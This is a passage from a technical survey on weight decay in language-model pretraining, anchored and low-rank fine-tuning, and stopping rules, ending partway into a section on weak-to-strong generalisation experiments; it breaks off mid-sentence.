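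Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, point out that this view has a formal weakness because it treats the updates as given, although each update depends on the current weights. They still find the view useful because it predicts how the best coefficient changes between runs. It is also compatible with the account based on effective step size, since both depend on the product ηλ_wd.

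### Longer runs need less decay

Bergsma and colleagues varied weight decay together with model size, batch size and amount of data. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, and checked their predictions on models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. They measured the memory as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = 1/(ηλ_wd·S)

Here S is the number of steps and η is the peak step size. For a model with 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best τ stayed almost constant as the batch grew from 63 to 2,016 sequences. A larger batch means fewer steps for the same data, so the best weight-decay coefficient rises in proportion to the batch size.

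The best τ depends on the amount of data. It is about 1 at one token per parameter and falls roughly as the inverse square root of that ratio, to about 0.2 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.08 at 140. In longer runs, the final weights should therefore average over a smaller fraction of training. For a fixed model and batch size, quadrupling the data quadruples the number of steps and roughly halves the best τ, so the best weight-decay coefficient also roughly halves. Wang and Aitchison had recommended a constant τ, based on image tasks with several passes through the data.

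Tuning the weight-decay coefficient brings modest gains. For the same model with 610 million parameters, it lowered the validation loss from 2.595 to 2.579 at the smallest batch size and from 2.923 to 2.891 at the largest, 8,064, but made no difference at a batch size of 252. The reduction at the largest batch size means the model gives the correct token about 3% more probability on average. Tuning weight decay still worked better than tuning the step size at six of the eight batch sizes.

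Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same dependence on run length. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 1 to 16.8 billion tokens. With AdamW, a decay coefficient of 0.5 gave a lower loss than 0.1 at every length except the longest, which is about 135 tokens per parameter. Using no decay was worse than using 0.1, and for most optimisers the gap grew with run length. They kept the step size η fixed when they changed the coefficient, so the advantage of strong decay on short runs may come partly from larger effective steps, which a higher η could also have provided.

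Two other studies found no benefit from decay, or from strong decay, when the model sees its data once. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, and those without decay converged faster. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that, in single-epoch training, a coefficient of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. Neither result rules out a benefit from a well-chosen coefficient. Studies that compare only two values can easily reach opposite conclusions if their step sizes or run lengths differ.

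### Repeated text

Unique text is limited, and a developer with more computing power than one pass over it requires can train for several epochs. The model can then overfit, and weight decay again serves its traditional role of reducing overfitting.

Ni and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they kept the model size and total number of training tokens the same, but replaced one pass over 96 billion tokens with 96 passes over one billion. Removing weight decay then severely worsened the validation loss and benchmark scores of ordinary language models. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, still had somewhat better final results with decay, but removing it had little effect, probably because random masking changes the prediction task on each pass, much as data augmentation changes repeated images.

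The best weight-decay coefficients for repeated text can be far above 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 300 million parameters did best with a coefficient of 1.6 over 16 epochs, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did best with 3.2 over 8 epochs. Without enough decay, the larger model could look worse than the smaller one. The larger model's higher coefficient agrees in direction with the best ridge penalty for isotropic inputs, σ²γ, which also grows with the number of parameters per example. The comparison does not test the formula, because it uses only two models, trained for different numbers of epochs.

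With strong decay, training and validation loss also fell more slowly at first, and the advantage appeared only by the end of training. D'Angelo and colleagues saw the same pattern in training loss without repeated data, so larger effective steps probably contribute here too. An experiment on repeated text with matched effective step sizes would show how much of the benefit comes from regularisation.

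Other studies agree that repeating data calls for more weight decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports this for models with 30 million and 370 million parameters. The smaller model needed the larger increase, with coefficients as high as 1.6, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the larger model needed more. The number of training steps could explain the difference. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a smaller model trains for fewer steps, and the formula of Bergsma and colleagues gives a larger coefficient for a shorter run.

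*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* compares weight-decay coefficients of 0.1 and 1.0 on 250 million unique tokens. The weaker decay gave a lower loss until the compute budget reached about 3.2·10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly enough to train a model with 300 million parameters for seven epochs. Beyond this point, the stronger decay gave a lower loss and allowed it to keep falling as compute increased.

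The choice of which parameters to decay can also matter. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes an improved recipe that uses the same token vectors for input and output and applies weight decay to them too. The recipe also rearranges the text into new sequences in each epoch, so the improvement is not due to decay alone. The results come from dense models trained with AdamW on one heavily filtered data set, and the paper's 70-billion-parameter example is an extrapolation.

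### Pretraining decay and later fine-tuning

In the sweeps so far, the best coefficient is the one that gives the lowest pretraining loss. But most developers then fine-tune the model, and a different coefficient may be best after fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Plasticity here means how well a pretrained model learns a new task with further training.

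They pretrained models from two open families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with different decay coefficients and otherwise identical settings within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. Six required step-by-step reasoning on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one trained the model to avoid harmful answers. The table gives the best coefficient before fine-tuning and the best coefficient after it, based on the average over the six reasoning tasks for the latter.

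| Model | Tokens per parameter | Coefficients in pretraining | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 10 values from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 10 values from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 11 values from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

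In four of the five groups, the best model after fine-tuning used more weight decay than the model with the lowest pretraining loss. In the fifth, the 4-billion-parameter group, the same value was best on both measures, but Han and colleagues tried only three values. In that group and in the shorter OLMo-2 runs, the best value after fine-tuning was 1.0, the largest they tried, so the optimum could be higher.

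The step size and batch size of each run can be used to convert its weight-decay coefficient into a memory length. In the four groups with 20 tokens per parameter, a coefficient of 0.1 gives a memory between 1.7 and 4.2 times the length of the run. The average therefore still gives substantial weight to early updates at the end of training, so it is unsurprising that a larger coefficient lowered the loss. In the shorter OLMo-2 runs, the coefficient with the lowest loss, 0.6, gives a memory of 29% of the run, not far from the roughly 20% that Bergsma and colleagues' results suggest. The coefficient that was best after fine-tuning gives 17%.

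The OLMo-2 runs with 140 tokens per parameter show the conflict between the two goals most clearly. The pretraining loss was 2.6088 with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the models with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the model with 0.1, so a developer who selected by pretraining loss would have picked the worst of the three for these tasks.

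In this group, strong decay lowered accuracy before fine-tuning. The average on five general benchmarks was 61% with a coefficient of 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0. Han and colleagues say that decay does not seem to affect this accuracy, which is true of the coefficients that were best after fine-tuning but not of 1.0 in the longer runs. They also found that more plastic models sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

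An alternative explanation is that decay shrinks the weights, so that each fine-tuning step is larger relative to them. At the balance described above, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 reduces the weight norm about threefold. If so, a model pretrained with weak decay might do equally well with a larger fine-tuning step size. Han and colleagues varied this step size by a factor of six, along with the batch size and the fine-tuning decay, in 216 runs on two mathematics and science data sets. With the best settings for each model, more pretraining decay still gave better results. This is good evidence against the explanation, though it covers only the shorter OLMo-2 runs.

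The experiments do not show whether decay itself is necessary or whether larger effective steps during pretraining would have the same effect. Han and colleagues found that stronger decay helped at each of three pretraining step sizes. But unlike D'Angelo and colleagues, they did not train a model without decay whose effective step size matched that of a run with decay.

### Why pretraining decay might help

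To look for an explanation inside the pretrained models, Han and colleagues first trained simple linear classifiers to recognise a text's sentiment or topic from the models' internal signals. The classifiers were generally more accurate when the model had been trained with more weight decay, at every layer and in all five groups. Because the information needed for fine-tuning is already easy to extract, the model may have less to learn during fine-tuning.

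The second difference concerns attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model computes these amounts using a product of two weight matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argue that a squared penalty on the two matrices acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product, which favours low rank. This is the same kind of argument that showed a squared penalty acting as an ℓ1 penalty in diagonal networks. The argument does not transfer directly to AdamW, whose limit involves a bound on the largest weight, so the effect on rank has to be measured. In the shorter OLMo-2 runs, a weight-decay coefficient of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of this product, while 0.1 left it almost full. A second product, which determines what information attention passes on, kept nearly full rank even at 1.0.

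Lower rank is not always better. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the second product collapsed when the coefficient rose above 1.0, and performance fell sharply at the same point.

Finally, decay reduced the gap between validation loss and the finished model's loss on its own training text. So even after a single pass, the model retains something specific to the text it has seen, and stronger decay makes it retain less. This is a form of regularisation, though a small gap may have little effect on validation loss. Decay could also produce this pattern by making the final weights depend less on updates from early batches.

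Han and colleagues acknowledge that all three differences are correlations. Changing the coefficient changes the internal signals, the rank and the gap together, so the experiments cannot show which of them improves fine-tuning. The coefficient's effect on fine-tuned performance is better supported, because Han and colleagues varied only the coefficient.

The scale of the experiments is the main limit on the practical advice. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 140 tokens per parameter. Ni and colleagues note that Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The weight-decay coefficient that worked best after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 between 20 and 140 tokens per parameter, and it may fall further in longer runs. Han and colleagues accept that a lower pretraining loss could matter more than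 plasticity at that scale. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning that often follows it.

### What developers use

According to Han and colleagues, a weight decay of 0.1 has become a kind of default for language models. They cite GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo 2 among the runs with known settings. The GPT-3 team said they used decay to provide a small amount of regularisation, but D'Angelo and colleagues doubt that this is its main effect.

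Information about newer models is incomplete. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the pretraining optimisers of prominent language models. Every disclosed optimiser in the list is a version of Adam, AdamW or the newer method Muon, but many developers disclose nothing. The peak step sizes for Adam and AdamW range from 0.00006 to 0.001, but the list doesn't give decay coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.1, the memory would range from about 167,000 steps at the smallest step size to 10,000 at the largest, so two developers who both use the default can apply very different amounts of decay.

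Muon changes the update for each weight matrix so that it has nearly the same size in every direction. Its original version applies no decay to most weight matrices. Semenov and colleagues compared it with D-Muon, which applies decay to all parameters, and D-Muon reached a much lower loss on models with 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. They attribute this mainly to decay, but the original version also uses a separate step size for its matrices, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of decay. The result fits the explanation based on effective step size. Muon's updates do not shrink with the gradient, so if the weights keep growing, each update becomes smaller relative to them.

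If weight decay mainly serves to control the effective step size, developers could instead fix the norm of each weight matrix and choose the relative step size directly. Wen and colleagues (2025), whom Han and colleagues cite, propose replacing weight decay with such a method, which they call hyperball optimisation.

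## Fine-tuning experiments: staying close to the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a new task, usually with far fewer examples. In pretraining, weight decay can safely erase the starting weights because they are random. In fine-tuning, the starting weights hold everything the model has learned, and training can damage earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. This is a reason to keep the weights close to their starting values, but a tight limit may prevent changes that the new task requires.

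### How little ordinary weight decay does

Suppose AdamW fine-tunes a language model for 3,000 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.1. Decay alone multiplies each weight by

(1 − 10⁻⁵ × 0.1)^3,000 ≈ 0.997

Over the run, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.3%, or half as much if the step size falls linearly to zero. The timescale of decay, 1/(ηλ_wd), is a million steps, so the run is far too short for decay to pull the model towards zero.

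Weight decay shrinks a weight of 0.02 by about 0.00006 over this run. Adam's updates change it by roughly 10⁻⁵ per step, which adds up to about 0.0005 if their signs are random and 0.03 if they all have the same sign. The small step size and the short run therefore limit how far the weights move much more than decay does.

Weight decay can matter more in image experiments, which often use SGD with larger steps. In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) trained for 300 epochs with various step sizes and decay coefficients. By their update rule, decay during training on 5,994 bird photographs removes about 0.4% of each weight at the default settings and about 31% at the largest values they tried.

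### Penalties and hard limits

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed the anchored penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point, in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. It minimises

L(w) + (α/2)‖w_p − w0‖² + (β/2)‖w_n‖²

Here w_p are the pretrained parameters, w0 their starting values and w_n the parameters of any new layers. Usually the only new layer is the final classification layer. It has no pretrained values, so the penalty pulls its parameters towards zero.

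Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, instead set a hard limit γ on how far each layer can move. After every step, they scale back any change that exceeds it:

W ← W0 + (W − W0)·min(1, γ/‖W − W0‖)

In a linear model, penalising the distance from the pretrained weights gives the same set of solutions as limiting it. For example, in the two-parameter problem with a start at (2, −1), a distance limit of 1 and an L2-SP penalty coefficient of about 6.2 both give about (2.45, −0.11).

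Gouk and colleagues argue that this equivalence does not carry over to deep networks. Suppose, for example, that a network has three options: a training loss of 1 at the pretrained weights, 0.9 at distance 1 and 0 at distance 2. With the penalty (λ/2)·distance², the totals are 1, 0.9 + λ/2 and 2λ. The middle option beats the first only if λ is below 0.2, and beats the last only if λ is above 0.6, so no value of λ selects it, whereas a hard distance limit of 1 does. This can't happen with a convex loss, because each extra unit of distance then lowers the loss by no more than the one before.

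The next table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-101, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on seven smaller data sets. The method in the last row limits the sum of the absolute changes to each unit's input weights.

| Restriction | Aircraft | Flowers | Pets | Caltech | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 76.7% | 84.2% | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| L2-SP | 60.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 79.9% | 77.1% |
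| Hard limit on Euclidean distance | 69.6% | 86.9% | 90.5% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Hard limit on row sums | 72.0% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Hard limits did better than L2-SP on average, though not on Caltech. Gouk and colleagues measured how far each layer had moved and found many layers exactly at their limit, whereas L2-SP produced no such pattern. Very wide limits reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because early stopping already kept the weights from moving far.

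These gains may be overstated for two reasons. First, Gouk and colleagues used Adam throughout, which makes the pull of any squared penalty uneven. This affected their version of L2-SP but not the hard limits, which worked as intended. Second, their unrestricted baseline was weak. Li and colleagues reached about 87% on Aircraft with ordinary weight decay, SGD and a closely related network. The two studies' settings differ, but much of the 20-point gain on Aircraft may come from correcting a poor training procedure.

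### When the new task is unlike the old one

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine found that L2-SP clearly outperformed decay to zero, but they tested it on new tasks that were close to the pretraining data. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks and gave both methods the same amount of tuning. The table shows the error rates from both papers.

| New task | Decay to zero, 2018 | L2-SP, 2018 | Decay to zero, 2020 | L2-SP, 2020 |
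|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 18.6% | 14.9% | 16.79% | 13.86% |
| Caltech objects | 14.7% | 13.6% | 14.98% | 14.45% |
| Indoor scenes | 20.4% | 15.8% | 23.00% | 21.77% |
| Birds | – | – | 22.51% | 22.32% |
| Cars | – | – | 10.10% | 9.59% |
| Flowers | – | – | 5.70% | 5.28% |
| Aircraft | – | – | 13.03% | 13.31% |

The two papers' indoor results are not comparable because the 2018 model was pretrained on photographs of places and the 2020 model on ImageNet.

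In the 2020 results, L2-SP had the lower error on six of the seven tasks. Its largest advantage was on dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet. Decay to zero did better only on aircraft, by 0.28 points, or about nine of the 3,333 test images. On the last four tasks, which Li and colleagues classed as dissimilar, the two methods differed by about half a point or less, so their conclusion that decay is competitive on such tasks is fair.

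Li and colleagues also doubted that L2-SP works by keeping the weights close to their starting values. On the dogs dataset, its penalty term grew sharply early in training and then levelled off, so the weights moved a good deal even in the best run. They suggest that L2-SP helps by keeping the norm of the weights stable. In networks with batch normalisation, weight decay towards zero shrinks the weights and so increases the effective step size, which is harmful if the task needs only small changes. A smaller step size might then bring the same benefit as L2-SP.

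Their results on step size support this idea. With momentum m, the effective step size is η/(1 − m), since momentum adds up successive gradients. The best value was 0.001 for dogs, 0.05 for birds and 1.0 for aircraft. All runs had the same number of epochs, so the best training time t was about a thousand times shorter for dogs than for aircraft. In a linear model, that is like stopping a thousand times sooner on dogs.

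Reducing the effective step size from 0.1 to 0.005 lowered the error on dogs from 17.2% to 10.2%, but raised it on aircraft from 17.6% to 24.4%. Removing weight decay changed each of these errors by less than half a percentage point. The best step size also depended on the pretraining data. For birds, it fell from 0.05 to 0.005 when the model had been pretrained on photographs of plants and animals instead of ImageNet. For networks trained from random weights, the best step size was much larger and nearly the same for every task.

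Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) report results in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification* that suggest when an anchor helps. They compared training only the final layer on top of pretrained features with training the whole network from random weights. The table shows test accuracy on four tasks.

| New task | Frozen features | Random start | Fine-tuning, decay to zero | Fine-tuning, L2-SP |
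|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 83.4% | 67.2% | 83.69% | 84.52% |
| Textures (DTD) | 74.6% | 66.8% | 77.30% | 78.32% |
| Cars | 64.2% | 92.7% | 94.59% | 94.42% |
| Aircraft | 59.9% | 88.8% | 93.78% | 93.29% |

L2-SP helped on the two tasks where frozen pretrained features beat a random start, and hurt on the other two. Plested and colleagues' own figures for textures contradict their description of L2-SP as worse on all the tasks unlike ImageNet. Textures look very different from ImageNet photographs, yet the pretrained features suit them well. The performance of frozen features may therefore be a better guide to whether L2-SP will help than how similar the images look, though four tasks are too few to establish a rule.

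Plested and colleagues also tried applying L2-SP only to the lower layers, which tend to hold more general features, and decaying the upper layers toward zero. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on cars and all of it on aircraft. Using smaller step sizes in the lower layers, without L2-SP, worked even better, reaching 94.86% on cars and 94.50% on aircraft. Choosing step sizes layer by layer can therefore have much the same effect as an anchored penalty.

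### A smaller generalisation gap at the cost of accuracy

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, an October 2026 study of textures, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues show why a restriction on distance from the starting weights should not be judged by the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. They prove that, if the starting weights are chosen independently of the training data and a stability condition holds, the gap for networks within distance R of those weights is at most of order R/√M, where M is the number of training examples. Their experiments use a network whose filters they set by hand to compute wavelet statistics, so the starting weights are informative but not pretrained.

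They then fine-tuned this network with different penalties on the distance from its initial filters. These are the results with all the training data, on DTD and on MINC-2500, a set of photographs of materials.

| Penalty on distance | DTD accuracy | DTD gap | MINC accuracy | MINC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3% | 48.0 | 57.2% | 20.2 |
| 0.1 | 42.3% | 46.0 | 53.3% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 40.8% | 42.6 | 50.0% | 3.0 |
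| Filters frozen | 35.4% | 13.9 | 40.6% | 0.4 |

Stronger penalties lowered both training and test accuracy. Training accuracy fell faster, so the gap between them shrank, as the bound suggests. With a tenth of the DTD examples, where the penalty might be expected to help, accuracy was between 19.1% and 19.3% at all three strengths.

The initial weights mattered more than the penalty. Without a penalty, the same architecture reached 34.1% on DTD when trained from random weights, compared with 43.3% when trained from the wavelet filters.

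Zhang and colleagues conclude that decay to zero harms accuracy and that anchoring avoids much of this harm. But they tested decay only on the randomly initialised network, so they did not compare the two penalties from the same starting weights, and the effect of decay on the wavelet network is unknown. Strong decay reduced the randomly initialised network's accuracy on DTD to 2.5%, close to chance for 47 classes. On MINC with a tenth of the data, however, moderate decay raised accuracy from 33.9% to 41.6%.

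### Which parameters to anchor

So far, the anchor has applied to all the pretrained layers or to whole blocks of them. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) shows that whether L2-SP works at all can depend on which parameters are anchored. In the paper's main experiment, the correct labels depend on 21 features of a 500-dimensional input. The hidden layer starts with 20 of these features and one further unit with tiny random weights. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples has to teach this unit the missing feature without damaging the other 20.

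L2-SP worked well when it penalised only the hidden weights, and much worse when it penalised all parameters. This is because a large output weight a can make up for small hidden weights u, as in the earlier calculation of the weight decay penalty in a ReLU network. Suppose the new feature needs |a|·‖u‖ = 1 and both sets of weights start near zero. If both are penalised, the penalty is at least λ. If only the hidden weights are penalised, a unit with ‖u‖ = 0.01 and a = 100 has a penalty of just 0.00005λ. L2-SP then barely penalises the new feature, but still penalises changes to the old features as much as before.

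Smaller steps on the hidden weights can again replace the penalty. Boursier and Flammarion also trained the output weights with a step size 1,000 times that of the hidden weights, and the model kept its old features while learning the new one. They prove that in an idealised version of this method, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension d but does not depend on m, the number of features already learned. Learning all m + 1 features from random weights would take at least on the order of m·d examples. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular, that d is at least of order m², and that the pretrained features are exactly right.

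Boursier and Flammarion repeated the experiment with a network they had actually pretrained, on a task that reused only half of its old features. Both methods still learned the new feature with little damage to the old ones, though they needed more examples. L2-SP did somewhat worse than separate step sizes, even though Boursier and Flammarion had tried about a dozen penalty strengths and only three or four step sizes. They warn that L2-SP could hinder fine-tuning when a task needs small changes to the old features.

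Full fine-tuning with one step size for all layers also reached almost zero training loss, but it distorted the old features and had a much higher test loss. The distortion was hard to see in the weights. Moving an old feature by about 8% of its length, which left a cosine similarity of about 0.997 between the old and fine-tuned versions, was enough to harm predictions.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune language models. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W0 and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses

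W = W0 + BA

If W0 has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, the adapter has 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W0. B starts at zero, so training begins at the pretrained model. The adapter limits the rank of the change but not its size, since even a rank-one change can be arbitrarily large.

Weight decay on an adapter shrinks B and A, which pulls the model back towards W0, whereas decay on the full weights pulls it away from W0. The proportional effect can also be larger, because decay shrinks both factors and adapters often train with larger step sizes. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a coefficient of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, decay alone would multiply each factor by about 0.94 and their product by about 0.89. This would remove about 11% of the learned change, while the same coefficient removed 0.3% of the pretrained weights in the earlier example. A decay coefficient from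 full fine-tuning therefore has a different effect on an adapter.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned the new subject substantially less well but better preserved the model's abilities in other areas. It also reduced forgetting more than weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did. The arithmetic above suggests why decay at ordinary strength would do little. In full fine-tuning, the change in the weights had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA adapters allow, so those adapters could not have made the same change.

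A method that reduces both forgetting and learning is not necessarily better than full fine-tuning, because stopping full fine-tuning sooner also reduces both. A fair comparison must measure how much forgetting each method causes at the same accuracy on the new task.

Later work suggests that the direction of the change matters as well as its rank. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices that are nearly unrelated to the pretrained ones, whereas full fine-tuning does not. LoRA still caused less forgetting overall than full fine-tuning, but these directions accounted for much of the forgetting that did occur. Scaling them down after training reduced forgetting, and this direct intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation.

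### Distance in weights or change in outputs

Moving the weights the same distance can harm one pretrained model more than another. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers attribute this to longer pretraining making the weights more sensitive to any change, including random noise. A distance limit that is safe for one version may therefore be too loose for a later one.

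Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *RL's Razor*. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the better ones. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at similar performance on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the change in the model's outputs on the new task, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' output probabilities. Distance in weights predicted forgetting less well.

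Distance from the pretrained weights can be misleading. In a linear model, a small move along a strong input direction can change predictions more than a much larger move along a weak one. With batch normalisation, the length of many weight vectors has no effect on predictions, as Li and colleagues pointed out in their criticism of L2-SP. The small rotation in Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, though, did noticeable harm.

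These examples count against plain Euclidean distance but not against every measure based on the weights. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the KL divergence is approximately

½·ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction affects the output probabilities. A small change in outputs is thus itself a squared distance in weights, in which sensitive directions count for more. The approximation fails for large changes, and F is too big to store in full for a language model.

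Change in outputs, if measured only on the new task, can also fail to show which fits forget the old one. In the two-parameter example, suppose (2, −1) is a pretrained model and fine-tuning must fit the label 5 for the input (1, 2). Every exact fit changes that prediction from 0 to 5, so the change in outputs on the new task is the same for all of them. But for the old input (2, −1), the pretrained model and the exact fit (3, 1) both predict 5, whereas the exact fit (1, 2) predicts 0. Distance from the start correctly identifies (3, 1) as the fit that forgets nothing. The measure of Shenfeld and colleagues is more informative when a task has many acceptable answers, as language tasks often do, because models can then solve it with very different output probabilities.

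In practice, the safest measure is the change in performance on the old tasks. If no old data are available, the change in outputs on varied general text is a reasonable substitute. Distance in weights is most useful for comparing runs that share a pretrained model and training method, and as a constraint during training, since limiting it takes little compute.

### Choosing when to stop

When the labels are correct and only the new task matters, the ordinary stopping rule applies: keep the version with the lowest validation error on that task. Retained abilities can call for an earlier stop. Suppose the new task needs a change of size 1 in each of two directions, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.05, and that the old task is harmed only by movement in the second. At time t the errors are

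new task: exp(−2t) + exp(−0.1t)

old task: (1 − exp(−0.05t))²

| Training time t | New-task error | Old-task error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

No single stopping time is best for both tasks. A developer who can accept an old-task error of at most 0.05 should stop at about t = 5. One who gives both errors equal weight should stop at about t = 14, where their sum is lowest. The validation error on the new task keeps falling, so a developer who monitors only that error won't see the old-task error rising.

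In practice, the developer saves the model regularly during fine-tuning and tests each version on both the new task and the old ones. The developer can discard any version that another beats on both, then choose among the rest by setting a maximum acceptable loss of old abilities or by weighting the two results. It is better to fix the limit or weighting before looking at the results, and to use separate data for the final evaluation. Like old abilities, unwanted changes in behaviour, such as a greater willingness to answer harmful requests, need their own test at each saved version.

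Early stopping works well in this example because the direction that is safe to change is also the one the model learns fastest. Boursier and Flammarion found a less favourable case when they trained the output layer first and then the whole network. The test loss was lowest at epoch 160 of 5,000, before the network had learned the new feature. The network later learned that feature to some extent, but by then training had distorted the old ones and the test loss was higher. No stopping time in that run gave both a well-learned new feature and intact old ones, but L2-SP on the hidden weights and separate step sizes for the two layers did.

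## Experiments on language models trained with weaker models' labels

Most of the theorems on weak teachers concern students that have fixed features and start from zero. But a language model starts with much knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning can change all its layers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the founding experiments on such students in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that problem, they used a small language model to supervise a large one.

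### Teachers, students and the gap between them

Each experiment uses three models. The teacher is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on true labels for half of the data. The student is a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the teacher's labels for the other half. A second copy of the larger model is fine-tuned on true labels, and its performance is treated as the ceiling for the student's. All the models belong to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varies by a factor of about ten million.

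If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's 70% and the ceiling 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%

A student that copies the teacher exactly has a PGR of zero. The measure is unreliable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. With a teacher at 79% and a ceiling of 80%, an error of one percentage point in the student's measured accuracy changes the PGR by 100 percentage points.

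Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best move. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

| Task | Length of training | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | up to 2 epochs, stopped on the teacher's labels | above 20% even for very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
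| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs | near zero for the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more for small gaps |
| Reward modelling | 1 epoch | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but usually by much less than the ceiling allowed. As students got larger, they recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess.

### When accuracy peaks

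When the student was only slightly larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training. When it was much larger, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch.

The fall during the first epoch comes from the student learning a pattern in the teacher's errors that carries over to new inputs. Memorising individual examples cannot explain it, because the student has not yet seen any example twice.

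On reward modelling, stopping at the peak raised the PGR by about 5 points. On language questions, it raised the PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping based on the teacher's labels, so the teacher's labels gave only about a third of the possible gain. In the example with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. Burns and colleagues note that these gains may be slightly too high because they took the highest point of a noisy curve.

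### Stopping without true labels

Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" to use true labels to decide when to stop training, because the experiment represents a case in which people cannot reliably judge the right answer. A developer with plenty of true labels would not need the weak teacher.

Held-out examples with the teacher's labels are a poor substitute for ones with ground-truth labels. They measure agreement with the teacher, so a copied error raises the score as much as a correct answer does. They can still show when a student is memorising individual training examples, which may be why early stopping based on them helped at all.

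Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that choosing a better stopping rule is not enough to solve the problem. They study squared error and students whose predictions are linear in the labels, such as ridge regression or early-stopped gradient descent on frozen features. In one of their examples, two learning problems have the same inputs, teacher predictions and student predictions, so no procedure can distinguish them without true labels. But the student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's in the first problem and 3 lower in the second.

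The missing information can be small, however. For any two predictors f₁ and f₂ and the true rule f*, the difference in squared error is

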